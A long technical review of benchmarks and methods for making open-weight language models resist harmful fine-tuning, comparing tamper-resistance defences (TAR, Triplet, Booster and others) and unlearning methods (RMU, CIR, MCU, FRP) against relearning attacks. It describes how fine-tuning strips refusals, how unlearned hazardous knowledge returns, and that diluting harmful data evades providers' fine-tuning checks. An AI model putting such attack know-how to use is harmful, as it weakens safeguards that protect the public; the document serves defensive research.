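Of the defences in the first version of TamperBench, Triplet seemed to offer the best trade-off between capability and average harmfulness. It had the same MMLU-Pro score as the undefended model, and it lowered harmfulness averaged over malicious attacks by 0.25. It lowered worst-case harmfulness by only 0.01, so an attacker who tried every method would have gained almost as much as without the defence. The average still has some meaning, because an attacker who has to try several methods does more work, and Casper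 and colleagues argue that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

Even that advantage depended on which attacks were used. In the June 2026 version, the LoRA attack used 1,350 harmful examples instead of 64, and the attacks with special prompts used only harmful data instead of mixing 2% harmful data into harmless examples. Hiding the harmful data was a way to get past a company's checks on fine-tuning data, which someone with the weights doesn't face. The table shows how often three models still refused harmful requests after malicious tampering.

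| Model | Refusals, first version (%) | Refusals, June 2026 version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15 | 10 |
| Triplet | 38 | 9–13 |
| TAR | 32 | 38 |

The range for Triplet also covers rerouting, LAT and ReFAT. None of the four retained noticeably more refusals than the undefended model. TAR did, but the change to stronger attacks reduced its worst-case benefit from 0.21 to 0.12. Its accuracy before tampering barely changed between versions, so ordinary users lose about as much as before, but the accuracy lost per point of harm prevented rose from about 1.3 to 2.3.

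### Which TAR model was it?

TamperBench measures refusals, so the refusal version of TAR would be the natural one to test. It is publicly available, and the hosting company Featherless lists it as *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Refusal*. But Hossain and colleagues say only that the method's developers released the weights they tested. They compare their TAR model's loss of accuracy with the fall in MMLU that Tamirisa and colleagues had measured on the biology model, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they tested a biology model.

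If the tested model was the version trained to suppress biological knowledge, the 27-point loss resulted from that suppression, and the extra refusals are a by-product that TAR's developers never trained for. The ratio of 2.3 would then be an unfair measure of TAR as a defence of refusals. If the tested model was the refusal version, the damage is much greater than its MT-Bench score suggested. Either way, a released TAR model lost more than half its accuracy on a test that requires written reasoning, but the ratio shouldn't be used as a general measure of how much capability the method sacrifices.

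### Defences trained again from scratch

Released weights also limit comparisons because most defences are available for only one or two models. Hossain and colleagues therefore re-implemented seven methods to apply them to other models. Hossain's checkpoints on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, include TAR and T-Vaccine versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

CRL (contrastive representation learning) is the method behind Triplet. CTRL rewrites the training text to make it more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. RSN-Tune finds neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, excludes those that also matter for general tasks, and trains the rest on refusals.

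Booster simulates an attack, as TAR does, but only for a single step. If *h* is the model's loss on harmful examples, which an attacker wants to reduce, Booster adds to the ordinary training loss the penalty

*λ · (h before the step − h after the step)*

Suppose the step would reduce *h* from 2.0 to 1.5 and *λ* is 5, so the penalty is 2.5. If training moves the model to a point where the same step reduces *h* only from 2.0 to 1.9, the penalty falls to 0.5. The first step towards harmful answers now achieves less, although the model is no worse at giving them.

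Before the main comparison, the team checked whether each implementation gave some protection in a limited test. Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score.

| Defence | Test | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | Optimised prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% of attacks succeed | 5% |
| CTRL | LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Booster | LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness 0.18 | 0.03 |
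| TAR | Five fine-tuning attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness 0.76 | 0.72 |

T-Vaccine also passed its test, with 7% harmful answers after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. RSN-Tune did not improve safety after harmless fine-tuning, the situation it was designed for, and its developers' own code gave no benefit either. Any capability that RSN-Tune removes is therefore lost without a gain in safety.

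These checks, like those in many papers on defences, use one model and one or a few attacks at fixed settings. The Booster result is less impressive than it looks because the attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to only 0.18. In the first version of TamperBench, an attack with settings chosen by search reached 0.88 on undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Under the full protocol, CRL preserved capability but gave almost no protection from malicious fine-tuning. This is not surprising, because CRL was meant to resist hostile prompts and altered activations. The result matches that for rerouting, which also reduces capability very little and which fine-tuning removes just as easily.

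CTRL and T-Vaccine did far worse. At the settings tested, they reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and malicious fine-tuning still removed the safeguards. A large loss of capability therefore doesn't indicate strong protection. People may assume it does because the two happened to occur together in TAR.

A score of 0.07 on MMLU-Pro is also slightly below guessing, which suggests that forgotten facts alone don't explain the failure. Hossain and colleagues found that the CTRL model kept repeating the reasoning and answer from one of the worked examples in the test prompt instead of addressing the new question. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned the model on CTRL's harmless training data without CTRL's rewriting, while a separate rating of helpfulness hardly changed. So the loss came from the additional round of training,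 not from the rewriting that defines CTRL.

Comparing a defended model with the original measures the total capability loss for the user. Measuring how much of that loss the defence itself causes also requires a model given the same additional training on the same data without the defence.

### Tuning the defence as well as the attack

In the main comparison, the attacker gets 40 attempts to find good settings and the defender gets none. For two of the defences, Booster and TAR-V, Hossain and colleagues also gave the defender 30 attempts. TAR-V is a light version of TAR whose simulated attacks last one step instead of 64.

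The search could vary TAR-V's learning rate by a factor of a thousand and its number of harmful examples by a factor of eight. For Booster, *λ* could lie anywhere between 1 and 20. In each trial, the team trained a defended model, attacked it and recorded how harmful it became. To save compute, they used a weakened form of the best attack on the undefended model instead of searching for a new attack each time.

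The searched settings reduced the loss of capability in five of six cases, even though the search selected only for low harmfulness after the attack and ignored MMLU-Pro. If the default settings had been a sensible trade between safety and capability, a search for safety alone should have tended to increase the loss. It usually reduced the loss instead, so the defaults were damaging the models without a corresponding gain in safety.

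A capability loss measured at default settings is therefore best treated as the result of one particular training run. It may be much larger than the method requires, especially on a model that the method's developers never tried. Hossain and colleagues met this problem before they began the search. The 50 passes over the data recommended in CTRL's paper made their model lose much of its knowledge, so they used five. SDD, a self-degrading defence, had little effect until they raised the learning rate to 40 times the published value.

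The experiment doesn't show that tuned defences both preserve capability and protect well against attacks. The search scored each defence against one weakened attack, but a real attacker would search for a new attack after seeing the final model. If no setting offers much protection, the search may select a mild one that preserves capability only because it changes little. Tuning also requires more computation, because the original TAR simulates 48,000 attack steps in one training run and 30 trials would take 1.44 million.

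### One score for a whole attack

TamperBench reports the state of a model at the end of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the model throughout, on the grounds that one that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. They fine-tune each of 11 models for 500 steps with four kinds of biological training data and test it every 100 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a test of school science. The two combine into

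*tamper resistance = average over the attack of (safety × capability)*

Multiplying safety by capability at each step, before averaging, gives a low score to a model that is safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose safety is 0.9 and capability is 0.1 in the first half of an attack, and the values swap in the second half. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. Averaging the products gives 0.09, which better reflects that the model was never safe and capable at once.

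The single number still hides a lot. These three invented models all receive the same score:

| Model | Safety, first half | Safety, second half | Capability throughout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

A developer would want to treat these three models very differently. Model A is useful but has no effective safeguard. Model B is safe mainly because it has little capability of any kind. Model C has a safeguard that holds for 250 steps and then fails, so it offers some protection against an attacker who gives up early but none against one who continues.

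The score also combines the capability of the released model, which matters to ordinary users, with the capability of the attacker's copy later in the attack. A defence that leaves the released model intact but makes it collapse under harmful fine-tuning would lose points for that collapse, even though the collapse is how the defence prevents misuse.

TAR came last in the real results, with a score that Dahlgren and Muhamed give as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. That safety score means it answered only 8.3% of hazardous questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and its capability was below that level too. The model evidently failed to give valid answers to many questions of both kinds, and the formula counted each failure on a hazardous question as safety. Random guessing would score about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19,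 which is higher than TAR's score. The example configuration for TamperTest names the corrected biology model, TAR-Bio-v2, whose answers Qi and colleagues had found to be very sensitive to the format of the prompt.

Among the other 8-billion-parameter models, LAT scored 0.321, an undefended model 0.316 and rerouting 0.297. These differences are too small to support a ranking. Reducing the training batch size from eight to four moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between it and either defence. The undefended model was also Llama 3.1, while the defended ones derive from Llama 3. Zou and colleagues trained the rerouted model to block harmful answers rather than to lose biological knowledge, so a multiple-choice biology test measures little of its intended protection.

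### How far these comparisons reach

Both benchmarks cover small models, nearly all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and model size affects the harm score. After malicious tampering, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 for harmfulness and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84, though they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and convincing. A defence that only damages a model could lower its harm score in the same way. Larger models might also be better able to absorb a safeguard without losing other abilities, or better able to recover from it, and these experiments can't show which.

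TamperBench's main results also depend on one test of capability, MMLU-Pro. To check it, Hossain and colleagues looked at 28 cases in which an attack had reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least a tenth. In at least 79% of them, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming fell as well. This supports using MMLU-Pro to see whether an attack has broken a model, but it is weaker support for using it to measure how much capability a defence removes, because defences may damage different abilities than attacks do. MMLU-Pro also cannot detect over-refusal. The TamperBench toolkit includes XSTest for that purpose, and such a test is most needed for a method like CRL, which appears to do almost no damage when measured by MMLU-Pro.

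The defences compared in TamperBench are meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests. StrongREJECT suits them because it scores how specific and convincing an answer is, but it doesn't check whether the answer is correct. A model that had lost its hazardous knowledge could answer every request in confident detail and still be wrong. Defences that remove knowledge therefore need a test of how much hazardous knowledge the model retains.

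## Unlearning hazardous knowledge so that it does not return

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. If it worked perfectly, an attacker who removed a model's refusals would find no dangerous knowledge in it. New methods are usually compared with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced together with the WMDP test. In the comparison with TAR, RMU reduced general ability only slightly, but fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge it had suppressed. Several newer methods try to make the removal permanent, and their reported effects on general ability differ widely.

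### How RMU works

RMU uses a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text. The forget set for biology consisted of research papers used to write the WMDP questions, and the one for cybersecurity consisted of documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Let *h(t)* be the model's representation of token *t* at a chosen layer and *h₀(t)* the original model's representation of the same token. RMU picks a random direction *u* once and keeps it fixed, and a constant *c* sets how far along it to go. The loss is

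*loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retained tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²*

The first term pushes the model's activations on every hazardous token towards the same meaningless vector. The later layers then receive nearly the same input regardless of the question, so they can't compute the answer. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and *α* sets the weight of this term.

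An earlier version of the method, called CUT, computed its direction from the difference between prompts describing a novice and prompts describing an expert. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%.

The developers also tested whether RMU had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. They trained linear classifiers to pick the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This result does not establish that the knowledge was removed, because a model stores its knowledge in its weights and the classifiers used only activations, which RMU had filled with noise.

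### Why the knowledge comes back

Later work found that much of RMU's effect comes from the noise. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords, because once a hazardous concept appears, RMU distorts the model's representations of all later tokens in the prompt. The forum post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes an experiment in which cancelling the noise inside the model made it mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and restored a significant part, but not all, of its knowledge. RMU therefore seems to have a shallow effect, which is easy to reverse, and a smaller, deeper one.

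Fine-tuning can reverse the shallow effect without teaching the model anything hazardous. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it for one pass over harmless retain data. RMU had lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 42.4%. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RMU lowered the score from 58.3% to 47.9%, and the same fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%.

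An attacker can also fine-tune on hazardous text, but then a recovered answer might be something the model has just learned. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on 80% of them, and ask about the other 20%. They choose retraining facts that reveal as little as possible about the test facts, so correct answers must come largely from knowledge that the unlearning left in place. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), retraining in this test recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had supposedly removed.

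In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of unlearning. A model may stop expressing the knowledge, its internal representations of the knowledge may weaken, or it may become equivalent to a model that never saw the material. They argue that only the third is a meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, and that no method they reviewed achieves it.

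### Shared representations

Removing hazardous knowledge seems likely to reduce a model's general ability because hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap so much. A model uses many of the same concepts to explain how a dangerous virus spreads as it does to explain how a common cold spreads. Shankar and colleagues argue that knowledge is distributed and entangled across the model's weights, so targeted removal damages unrelated abilities.

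Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with a harmless fact. They computed the weight update that would make a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris. It was 84% similar to the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely, such as damaging the concept of a capital, and most of them also affect the model's recall of Madrid.

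The update to one layer's weights is the product of a gradient and the incoming activation *a*, and its effect on another fact with activation *b* is proportional to *a · b*. Suppose the activation is (5, 1, 0) for the French fact and (5, 0, 1) for the Spanish one, where the first number represents everything the two sentences have in common. An update computed on the French fact then has an effect proportional to 26 on that fact and 25 on the Spanish one.

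Sondej and Yang found that accepting more damage to a model did little to make unlearning more durable, though one might expect it to if shared representations are the problem. They did 50 unlearning runs and put each resulting model through the same fine-tuning attack. What a run removed before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% generally stayed removed, but the attack could reverse what the run removed after that point.

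They attribute both the capability loss from unlearning and its failure to last to damage to shared concepts. An attacker's data contains these concepts even if it contains none of the hazardous facts, so fine-tuning on it repairs them, and the facts that depended on them return. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error on these runs, and it may well differ for other models. Still, the result suggests that removing only what is specific to the hazardous fact could avoid the trade-off. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar argument against RMU, which adds noise without accounting for which features hazardous and harmless knowledge share.

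### Leaving the common directions alone

CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, filters each update before applying it. It collects the activations and gradients that the forget set produces and finds the directions in which they vary most, the principal components. Directions common to many texts are probably not specific to any one fact, so CIR subtracts the mean direction and the leading components, 24 for activations and 36 for gradients, and computes the update from what is left.

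In the example, this means deleting the first coordinate. The filtered activation for France is (0, 1, 0), which changes the French fact by an amount proportional to 1, down from 26, and leaves the Spanish fact unchanged. Because the effect on the French fact is smaller, this kind of unlearning needs larger steps or more of them.

Sondej and Yang combine CIR with a loss they call MLP breaking. The loss resembles rerouting but acts on the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, the layers thought to hold most factual knowledge. It also uses the dot product instead of the cosine, because a model can lower the cosine by adding a large unrelated vector, which leaves the original signal in place and disturbs the model's other behaviour.

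Minor component unlearning (MCU), from Xiao and colleagues, applies the same idea to the loss instead of the update. They first measured what happens along each principal component. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, which carry most of the variation between texts, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified linear model, they derive the share of the change that an attacker reverses along a component with variance *σ²* after *T* steps:

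*share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)*

where *k* is a constant. If *k · T* is 1, the attack reverses 98% of the change along a component with a variance of 4, but only 4% along one with a variance of 0.04. MCU therefore removes the mean and the top components from both the old and the new representations before computing the loss:

*MCU loss = max(0, P(h) · P(h₀) ÷ ‖P(h₀)‖²)*

Here *P* is the operation that removes them. The model can now lower the loss only by changing the minor components.

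Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions from WMDP. Their attack followed the Deeb and Roger design and made 100 passes over the retraining facts. The table gives MMLU after unlearning and WMDP accuracy before and after the attack, as percentages.

| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Before attack | After attack | Biology: MMLU | Before attack | After attack |
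|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The methods that kept the most general ability were also the hardest to reverse. In biology, RMU lowered MMLU by 19.6 points and prevented 14.2 points of harm, or 1.38 MMLU points lost per point of harm prevented. CIR and MCU together lowered MMLU by 0.6 points and prevented 37.6 points of harm, or 0.016 MMLU points lost per point of harm prevented.

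RMU looks much worse here than in its developers' tests or in the comparison with TAR, where it lost about 1.5 points. Xiao and colleagues pushed each method until the model scored close to chance on the forget set, which for RMU meant letting WikiText loss rise by more than 20%. Comparing the other rows is more informative.

Most of the benefit comes from CIR. Adding MCU to plain MLP breaking lowered accuracy after the attack by 3.8 points in cybersecurity and 1.3 in biology. Adding it to CIR lowered accuracy by a further 5.6 and 3.3 points, and lowered MMLU by 0.3 points each time. When Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally much before the attack, MCU still lowered accuracy after it, from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology. Its benefit therefore did not come from removing more knowledge initially. In cybersecurity, reaching that level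 of forgetting took 208 training steps with MCU and 96 without it.

To test whether the choice of components matters, they also removed 32 random directions. Accuracy after the cybersecurity attack was then 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone, compared with 31.6% when they removed the top 32 components. Adding MCU to CIR also helped on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so the benefit is not limited to Llama. On Qwen3-8B, biology accuracy after the attack was 26.1% with MCU and 35.5% without it.

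The test behind these figures is narrow. The attacker trains on the facts behind 80% of the questions, which leaves about 41 questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology for measuring accuracy. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the right option. This is smoother than counting correct answers, but a three-point gap in biology is still equivalent to only about one question. The attack also makes many passes over a few hundred short sentences, while attackers in the tests of filtered pre-training data described earlier trained on about 300 million tokens.

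In a harder test, the attacker had the original model and trained the unlearned model to reproduce its activations on the retraining facts. Accuracy with CIR and MCU rose only to 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. Anyone who has the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one, so the test mainly checks whether the knowledge is easy to reconstruct. Xiao and colleagues did not test prompts designed to extract the knowledge.

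### Sharpness-aware training

Another approach tries to make unlearning withstand small changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for nearby weights at which the unlearning loss is especially high, and computes its update there. If training succeeds, the knowledge is absent from the final model and from all models with similar weights, so a short fine-tuning run should not restore it.

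Xiao and colleagues added SAM to several methods, including NPO (negative preference optimisation), which adapts preference training by treating the forget set as answers to avoid. The table shows accuracy on WMDP after the relearning attack and on MMLU before it.

| Method | Hazard | After attack, without SAM | After attack, with SAM | MMLU, without SAM | MMLU, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
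| NPO | Cyber | 57.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| NPO | Biology | 66.7 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| RMU + CIR | Cyber | 50.5 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| RMU + CIR | Biology | 47.6 | 33.0 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | Cyber | 37.2 | 28.5 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | Biology | 29.7 | 31.4 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

SAM's best result, in the fifth row, beats MCU's 31.6% in cybersecurity without lowering the MMLU score. But the same combination did slightly worse than CIR alone in biology, and the large gain for RMU in biology came with a 6.5-point drop in MMLU. With NPO, SAM left the model's knowledge almost fully recoverable in both subjects. A developer would therefore need to test SAM in each case before relying on it.

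The published results also contain a probable error. The figures for plain MLP breaking with SAM are identical to the last decimal for cybersecurity and a set of questions about historical dates, so the table above omits that combination.

### Choosing which weights to remove

Chen and colleagues select individual weights, whereas CIR and MCU select directions. They reason that fine-tuning can only change a weight that its data uses, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation coming into it. If a weight is active on hazardous text and almost inactive on ordinary text, fine-tuning on ordinary text will barely change it, so a change that unlearning makes to that weight should last.

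For a weight *W* whose incoming activation has size *x_f* on the forget set and *x_r* on the retain set, they define

*forget importance = |W| · x_f ÷ x_r*

*retain importance = |W| · x_r ÷ x_f*

A weight of 0.5 with activations of 4 and 1 has a forget importance of 2 and a retain importance of 0.125. The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) then measures where an unlearning method made its changes:

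*FRAG = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)*

FRAG takes about a minute to compute for a 3-billion-parameter model and doesn't require running an attack. Across 30 unlearned models, a higher FRAG correlated with less recovery after fine-tuning (rank correlation of −0.78). The total distance the weights had moved was a much weaker predictor (−0.36), because weights can move far without the model losing the knowledge. For example, adding random noise to Qwen2.5-14B moved the weights almost as far as real unlearning did, but the model still answered 56.2% of the cybersecurity questions.

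Chen and colleagues turned the idea into an unlearning method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets to zero the weights that matter most for the forget set and least for the retain set. The older selective pruning (SP) method removes whole neurons on a similar principle. The attack is again one pass over harmless data, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | MMLU | WMDP cyber before attack | WMDP cyber after attack |
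|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 58.6 | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | SP | 57.2 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | FRP | 53.3 | 34.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Original | 78.8 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | SP | 76.4 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | FRP | 66.8 | 42.9 | 41.7 |

FRP lowered the Qwen model's MMLU score by 12 points and prevented 16.4 points of harm, a loss of 0.73 points per point prevented. SP lowered the score by 0.35 points per point prevented but protected much less. Moving from SP to FRP lowers MMLU by one point for each additional point of protection. Even with FRP, the model keeps about half of its above-chance knowledge of the subject.

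FRP chooses its targets carefully but still shows a clear trade-off. One likely reason is that it sets weights to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every weight matters to some extent for both kinds of text, so zeroing a weight also destroys its harmless uses. CIR can adjust the same weight slightly, in a direction that affects only the forget set.

FRP's protection on WMDP was also tested only against the weaker kind of attack. The reasoning behind FRP no longer applies once the attacker has hazardous text, which activates weights that harmless text does not. Chen and colleagues did test that case on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model can complete an answer from a short opening. For RMU on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, extraction strength rose from 0.05 to 0.12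 after fine-tuning on retain data, and to 0.76 when the data also included the forget set. For FRP, it rose from 0.09 to 0.13 and 0.20 respectively. FRP resisted relearning much better, but its score for retained ability was lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.66 for RMU.

### Splitting the cost in margin calibration

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of the capability loss from durable unlearning is avoidable. They worked mainly with TOFU, a benchmark built around invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on these authors and then has it unlearn some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the team can also train a reference model that has never encountered the forgotten ones, and compare the unlearned model with it.

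Their measure is the margin of the correct token:

*m = log p(correct token) − log p(most likely wrong token)*

The margin is the natural log of the correct token's probability divided by its closest rival's, so it is 1.10 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and −1.10 for 0.1 and 0.3. After unlearning with 14 different methods at three model sizes, the margin on forgotten answers stayed above that of a reference model that had never learned them in 41 of 42 cases. The correct answer was often no longer the model's first choice, but it was still closer to the top than in the reference model.

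Many unlearning losses stop too early because their gradient fades as the correct token becomes unlikely. Meanwhile the training on retained text continues to hold the margin up. Margin calibration adds a term whose gradient depends on the margin instead:

*margin loss = (1 ÷ κ) · log(1 + exp(κ · (m − m_ref)))*

where *m_ref* is the reference model's margin and *κ* is 5. The slope of this loss is 0.99 when the model's margin is 1 above the reference, 0.5 when they are equal and 0.007 when it is 1 below. The pressure therefore continues until the model is at least as unlikely to give the answer as one that never saw it. A second term keeps the model's output on general instructions close to the reference model's. The whole procedure is a short addition to a model that has already been through another unlearning method.

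The attacker fine-tuned each model on 20 of the forgotten questions, then asked it the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers' overlap with the correct text averaged 0.41 before margin calibration and 0.18 after it. The overlap fell for all 14 methods. Utility, a combined score for what the model should retain, fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This is a severe loss, but the score is a harmonic mean of nine measurements, so a single measurement near zero pulls the whole score down.

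Yin and colleagues then looked for the source of the loss. They suspected that some of the pressure fell on tokens that have nothing to do with the forgotten author. In the sentence "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", only the name is secret, but the margin loss also pushes against the ordinary words before it. They therefore multiplied the loss for each token by

*g = 1 − p_ref(correct token)*

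where *p_ref* is the probability from the reference model. An ordinary word that the reference model predicts with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and a name that it predicts with 0.02 gets 0.98. If misdirected pressure causes the loss, utility should recover.

They tried this on five methods. Each method keeps applying its own unlearning loss during margin calibration, but by then that loss has almost no effect for three of them. In the table, "even" means the original margin loss and "weighted" means the version with *g*.

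| Starting method | Its own unlearning loss | Utility, even | Utility, weighted | Answer overlap after attack, even | Answer overlap after attack, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Inactive | 0.211 | 0.290 | 0.246 | 0.282 |
| UNDIAL | Inactive | 0.207 | 0.234 | 0.282 | 0.267 |
| CRNPO | Inactive | 0.040 | 0.108 | 0.206 | 0.231 |
| GradDiff | Active | 0.109 | 0.044 | 0.158 | 0.072 |
| SimNPO | Active | 0.179 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.108 |

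The weighting restored some utility for all three methods whose own loss was inactive, and the attack recovered at most 0.036 more of the answers. The weighting lowered utility for the other two methods. Yin and colleagues had predicted this grouping before running the experiment.

To explain the two failures, they tested even and weighted margin losses, each with the method's own unlearning loss on and off. With SimNPO's own loss on, utility was 0.179 under the even margin loss and 0.065 under the weighted one. With SimNPO's own loss off, utility under the weighted margin loss was 0.154. The weighting itself therefore did little harm, but it weakened the margin loss enough for SimNPO's own loss to dominate the training.

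With GradDiff, by contrast, switching off the method's own loss raised answer overlap after the attack from 0.158 to 0.296, so this loss was providing much of the protection. None of the four combinations restored utility. Yin and colleagues conclude that the unlearning pressure itself causes this part of the drop in utility. Any pressure strong enough to push the margin below the reference also affects representations that the forgotten and retained facts share, wherever in the sentence the developer applies it.

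The experiment supports the first half of this account better than the second. It shows that moving pressure between tokens can't fix GradDiff, but another experiment in the same paper did improve it. When the team raised the weight on the term that preserves general behaviour from 0.05 to 0.2, GradDiff's utility doubled to 0.221 and answer overlap after the attack fell to 0.049. At a weight of 0.5, utility fell back to 0.105. Such jumps suggest that results vary a lot between settings, and perhaps between runs. The remainder is therefore what this remedy could not recover, and better targeting of directions, as in CIR, might recover more.

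### Harmless knowledge close to the forget set

RMU caused damage that an MMLU average can hide. When its developers looked at individual subjects, Zephyr-7B had kept its accuracy in college biology and college computer science, but its accuracy had fallen sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget sets. The questions in those two subjects are introductory ones that a nursing student or a system administrator might ask.

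This is partly because the retain set, WikiText, contains little virology, so training on it did little to preserve harmless knowledge about viruses. The developers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but unlearning worked better without them, because training on text so close to the forget set taught the model some of what it was meant to lose. RMU's sensitivity to keywords probably adds to the damage, since a harmless question about a virus may contain the same words as a dangerous one.

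The forget set can also be too broad. Sondej and Yang point out that existing collections of hazardous text are mostly benign, and that a method that suppresses whole research papers will also suppress the ordinary biology in them. They instead used three short sentences for each fact, with as little other content as possible, and found that this greatly reduced the damage. They also used a retain set of general biology text, which is closer to the hazardous material than WikiText is.

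That is encouraging for CIR and MCU, but Xiao and colleagues report only average MMLU scores. The 0.6-point loss for biology could be a small drop in every subject or a 34-point drop in virology alone. A study would need to report virology, medicine and basic biology separately to settle this.

Results for margin calibration show that a broad test can miss such losses. At 8 billion parameters, 11 of 14 methods stayed within 0.03 of their previous MMLU accuracy after calibration, but utility on TOFU fell for 9 of the 13 methods with results at that size. Yin and colleagues describe the loss as local to the benchmark, but for hazardous knowledge the equivalent would be a loss of harmless biology knowledge. MMLU accuracy can also fall sharply. For one method, JensUn, it fell from 0.669 to 0.235 at 8 billion parameters after margin calibration, which is below chance.

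### From test facts to a whole field

TOFU is a convenient test but a poor stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A model learns about TOFU's invented authors in a short fine-tuning run, from a few thousand question-and-answer pairs at most, and nothing else it knows depends on those facts. But it learns biology throughout pre-training, from many texts that explain and repeat one another, so removing biology should be harder and should do more damage to the model's other knowledge.

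Yin and colleagues report no results for margin calibration on WMDP, so its robustness and its large loss of utility both remain untested on hazardous knowledge. The method also needs a reference model trained without the hazardous material, and a developer who had one could simply release it. A variant that needs no such reference protected TOFU models almost as well, with an average answer overlap of 0.20 after the attack, but lowered utility further, to 0.07. FRP did carry over to WMDP, but it lowered MMLU scores more than RMU or SP did, and the attack was weaker than the strongest one used on TOFU.

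CIR and MCU have the best results on WMDP itself, but their forget sentences are paraphrases of the facts in the test questions. RMU's developers deliberately gave up this advantage. They built their forget set from papers and code on the same topics, without the test questions, because they aimed to remove a whole field from limited samples. The CIR and MCU results show that a developer can durably remove a few hundred known facts from an 8-billion-parameter model with almost no measured loss of capability. They do not show how the damage grows with the number of facts, or whether the model retains dangerous facts that were not on the list.

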